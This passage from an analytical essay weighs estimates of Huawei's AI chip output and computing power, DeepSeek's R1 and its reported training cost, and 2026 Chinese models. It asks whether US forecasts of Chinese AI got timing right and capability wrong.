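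Epoch AI suggests that the official figure covered only chips made entirely in China. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) supports this by describing the 200,000 chips as what Huawei could make "indigenously". If so, the department may have been right about how many chips Chinese factories could make, while giving Congress a number far below what Huawei would ship.

Chinese factories could plausibly make 200,000 910Cs a year, based on CSIS's production figures. A wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies, and 20% of them work fully. That leaves 16 good dies, enough for eight 910Cs at two dies each, and six remain after assembly losses. Making 200,000 would take about 2,800 wafers a month, or 14% of SMIC's 7-nanometre production. Making 800,000 would take more than half of that production, which Huawei also needed for its phones.

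Estimates of the yield, the share of dies that work, differ by a factor of two. Mizuho put it at about 30% for the 910C, the Financial Times reported 40%, and CSIS's sources insisted on 20%. CSIS suspects that the newspaper's sources included dies that work at reduced performance, so this disagreement too may come from people counting different things.

Future output is even harder to estimate from factory capacity. SMIC hoped to process 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. At six chips per wafer, that capacity could yield 3.6 million 910Cs a year, although CSIS thought SMIC was unlikely to devote all of it to them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else.

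An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and China makes very little of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. It expects another 750,000 to use slower memory and the rest to depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts. Analysts who counted only dies would repeat the mistake that the wartime economists made when they counted V-1 parts. News of the American plan to restrict memory leaked in August 2024, four months before the restrictions began, so Chinese companies knew roughly when the United States would act and had time to build the stockpile, which increased what they could produce afterwards.

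There are still no production records like those that settled the argument about German tanks. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis' figures because they are more detailed, which is reasonable, but detailed figures can still be wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* called 800,000 chips in 2025 a "very aggressive" assumption and double the highest public estimate. The claim about public estimates is hard to reconcile with Mizuho's forecast, and Epoch now treats 800,000 as the most likely figure.

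### From chips to computing power

Analysts often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, using an Nvidia chip from 2022 as the unit. The formula, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains it, is:

compute = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

For 2025, Epoch AI counts each 910B as about 0.35 of an H100 and each 910C as about 0.77. So 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs are equivalent to 70,000 and 460,000 H100s, or 530,000 in total. Epoch's 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000 seems too narrow, because if Huawei had produced only the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips, they would have equalled only about 154,000 H100s even if all of them were 910Cs.

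The formula also uses peak speeds, which chips rarely reach in practice. According to CSIS, DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance at inference (running a finished model for users). At that rate, the 600,000 910Cs are worth 360,000 H100s. If, hypothetically, a third of them sat idle, the rest would be worth 240,000 H100s. That is about half the 460,000 the formula gives, even if the chip count is correct.

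The chips may be much less useful for training a new model. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips and could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Much of the difficulty is in the software and in making thousands of chips work together. Both may improve, so the chips Huawei has already made could become more useful.

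Chip counts are especially misleading in comparisons with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026 (1.5 million against 5.9 million), but to supply less than 4% as much computing power (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). Even the fourfold disagreement about Huawei's 2025 chip production hardly affects whether it can rival Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 800,000 chips would have given Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power that year.

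The disagreement matters more for estimating whether China can train a particular model, because one developer needs only a small share of the world's chips. For that estimate, analysts must also count China's Nvidia chips, including about a million H20s that Nvidia reportedly shipped there in 2024 and an unknown number of smuggled ones. The House committee proposed that the Commerce Department base its export limits on a yearly medium- or high-confidence intelligence assessment of Chinese chips. Such an assessment would be more useful with separate confidence levels for Chinese production, foreign parts and working performance.

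### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's lead

DeepSeek, a subsidiary of a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning that it worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024.

Before R1's release, OpenAI had told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competition. R1 appeared about five months after that briefing. Katrina Mulligan, who handled OpenAI's relations with the national security agencies, described this at a conference in June 2025 and said OpenAI had not expected a Chinese company to be the first to catch up, according to The Washington Times (2025).

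OpenAI was therefore about right on the size of its lead but wrong about who would end it. CSIS quotes Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher, as saying that replicating o1 probably takes a few months once someone has the idea. If OpenAI reasoned the same way, it could have predicted when a competent company would catch up without knowing which companies were competent. The evidence for the briefing is limited because Mulligan described it after R1 came out, just as McCone recalled his forecast of the Chinese nuclear test after the explosion.

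There had been public signs that DeepSeek was capable. The best was probably its own research, including a May 2024 paper describing some of the methods behind its later models. The Financial Times had reported that DeepSeek's parent company owned more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had that many. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, adds that Chinese media had praised DeepSeek since 2023 and that some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot in the autumn of 2024.

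Some of these signs are much weaker than others. Many start-ups get flattering profiles, and The Cipher Brief also counts the size of DeepSeek's office as a sign, though it is almost no evidence of how good the company's models are. The chips and the research papers should have put the company on a short list of developers to watch, but they didn't show that it would match o1 by January.

Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. The Cipher Brief infers that the intelligence agencies had not warned them what DeepSeek had achieved, but acknowledges that it is hard to establish what the agencies knew beforehand because much of their work is classified.

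### What the $6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2,788,000 hours of computing on H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that comes to $5.576 million. Many people took this as the cost of building an advanced AI model, and on 27 January Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value.

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 covered only the final, successful training run. It left out the hundreds of earlier experiments, the later work that turned V3 into R1, and the cost of running the models for users. CSIS says DeepSeek's paper was very clear about this, so readers were mostly responsible for the mistake.

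SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers. It put their holdings at 50,000 of Nvidia's more recent chips: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. They also had at least 10,000 A100s. The spending estimate is nearly 300 times DeepSeek's figure, but both can be right, because DeepSeek's figure is the price of renting chips for a single training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated the price of buying servers for many purposes.

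The training figure is also a poor guide to how many chips DeepSeek owned, because the run would have cost the same on 2,000 H800s in about two months as on 10,000 in 12 days.

Whether DeepSeek also used H100s remains disputed. The United States never allowed their sale to China, so DeepSeek would have had a motive to hide any it used, and its denial is therefore weak evidence. Its engineering is better evidence, because many of its methods work around slow connections between chips, the main weakness of the H800. This strongly suggests that it trained on H800s, but doesn't rule out H100s elsewhere in its data centres.

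Investors who expected demand for chips to collapse were wrong. Rental prices for H100s rose as companies tried to run DeepSeek's models, and Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend nearly 50% more on chips and data centres than in 2024. Some commentators underestimated DeepSeek, dismissing its results as Chinese propaganda, but American researchers soon reproduced some of them.

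R1's success also didn't mean that DeepSeek could serve many people. Its service had outages, and the company had to stop accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it probably had too few chips.

### Was R1 predictable?

CSIS argues that neither R1's performance nor its cost should have surprised anyone. It cites Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. A training run that cost $15 million one year would cost $5 million the next. American developers had been making the same savings, but had used them to build stronger models. DeepSeek's models were broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, which is close to what one would expect from a good developer given that trend.

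This argument is persuasive about cost. But the trend could only be used to predict that somebody would build such a model, and CSIS agrees that it was surprising for a Chinese company to do it. Officials needed an estimate of Chinese developers' capabilities, which an industry-wide trend could not provide.

Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would keep Chinese language models from approaching ChatGPT's level, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Censorship did burden Chinese developers, but Xu apparently overestimated its effect on the models' general ability.

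R1 doesn't refute Ding's 2023 testimony, which was mainly about how widely China would use AI. A country can have excellent models that few of its factories use. Huawei's trouble with training is also a good reason not to treat every Chinese announcement as an achievement. But after R1, some Americans began to assume that China had more in reserve. In May 2025 Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, said he assumed that "their best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times. That is possible, but one surprise from a company that published its methods is weak evidence that other companies are hiding better models.

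### Official statements and new models in 2026

In March 2026 the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says the assessment gave AI much more prominence than the previous two. The 2025 assessment had described China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and the new one added that China was driving the adoption of AI "at scale". The passages Defense One quotes don't estimate how far China lags or how many chips it has, so they would have been consistent with almost anything Chinese companies released that year.

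The researcher Kyle Chan told the House committee on China in written testimony that the leading Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. He also argued that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching artificial general intelligence. If he is right, the gap between the best models is a poor measure of China's progress towards its goals.

When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described it as able to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. One public ranking placed it second in the world for web development, and another placed it alongside GPT-5.5. But CAISI's tests placed it closer to the older GPT-5.2. The first reports probably overestimated GLM-5.2, although it was still strong for its price.

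That same month the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. This was a timing estimate for AI in general, with little about how good Chinese models were. The claim about rivals comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which cited unnamed officials and gave no figures when it reported that China and Japan had "gotten closer, faster than intelligence agencies anticipated".

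Without the earlier forecast, nobody can tell how large the error was. If the agencies had expected China to be nine months behind and it was eight, the claim would be true but unimportant. The Japanese example is also weak, because the system Axios describes switches between other companies' models, including American ones. President Trump told the same outlet that the United States was "beating China by a lot", which is just as hard to check.

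Moonshot's Kimi K3 surprised observers again in July. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reported that American companies had appeared comfortably ahead for months, until a wave of Chinese models put that lead in doubt. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) said that China had gone from being up to five years behind to a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye". This exaggerates the change, since Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at about seven months. Some of the apparent progress came from correcting earlier underestimates of China's capability.

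Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It fell because competitors released new models, not because it had become worse, so its rank depended heavily on the date.

In an advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. China rejected the accusation and said many AI companies use distillation. If the agencies are right, analysts may have underestimated Chinese models because they counted China's chips and researchers but not what its companies could learn from American models. The advisory doesn't show how much of any model's performance came from distilling American models.

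Around the same time, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to its own model, Claude. If they did, tests of those companies' online services may sometimes have measured Claude instead. CAISI's results are not affected, because CAISI ran the models itself.

### How many cases fit the pattern

The table looks for the combination seen in Ukraine, right timing and wrong capability.

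| Case | Timing estimate | Capability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips for China, 2022 | Wrong: officials expected a delay of years | Too low |
| Huawei's 7-nanometre chip, 2023 | None on record | Too vague to grade |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | OpenAI's was about right | Too low for Chinese developers |
| Huawei's AI chips, 2025 | Not at issue | Disputed by a factor of four |
| GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 2026 | None on record | Early reactions to GLM-5.2 probably too high |
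| Chinese progress by June 2026 | Too slow, according to unnamed officials | Too low, by an unknown amount |

Only DeepSeek's R1 comes close to being a case of a correct warning with a wrong capability estimate, and the fit is loose. OpenAI estimated how long its lead would last, not when DeepSeek would release a model, and there is no public record of anyone giving officials a specific estimate of DeepSeek's ability. The 2026 reports describe a different error. If China advanced faster than the agencies expected, they were wrong about both timing and capability, as one would expect when both estimates come from the same forecast of progress.

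The public record therefore doesn't support the claim that American agencies keep predicting Chinese AI releases correctly while misjudging what the models can do. It better supports the narrower claim that many Americans underestimated the best Chinese developers before R1, though the evidence for that is mostly what people said after they were surprised. Testing the broader claim would require the agencies to release old forecasts that gave a date and expected performance for particular Chinese models, including models that arrived on time and surprised nobody.
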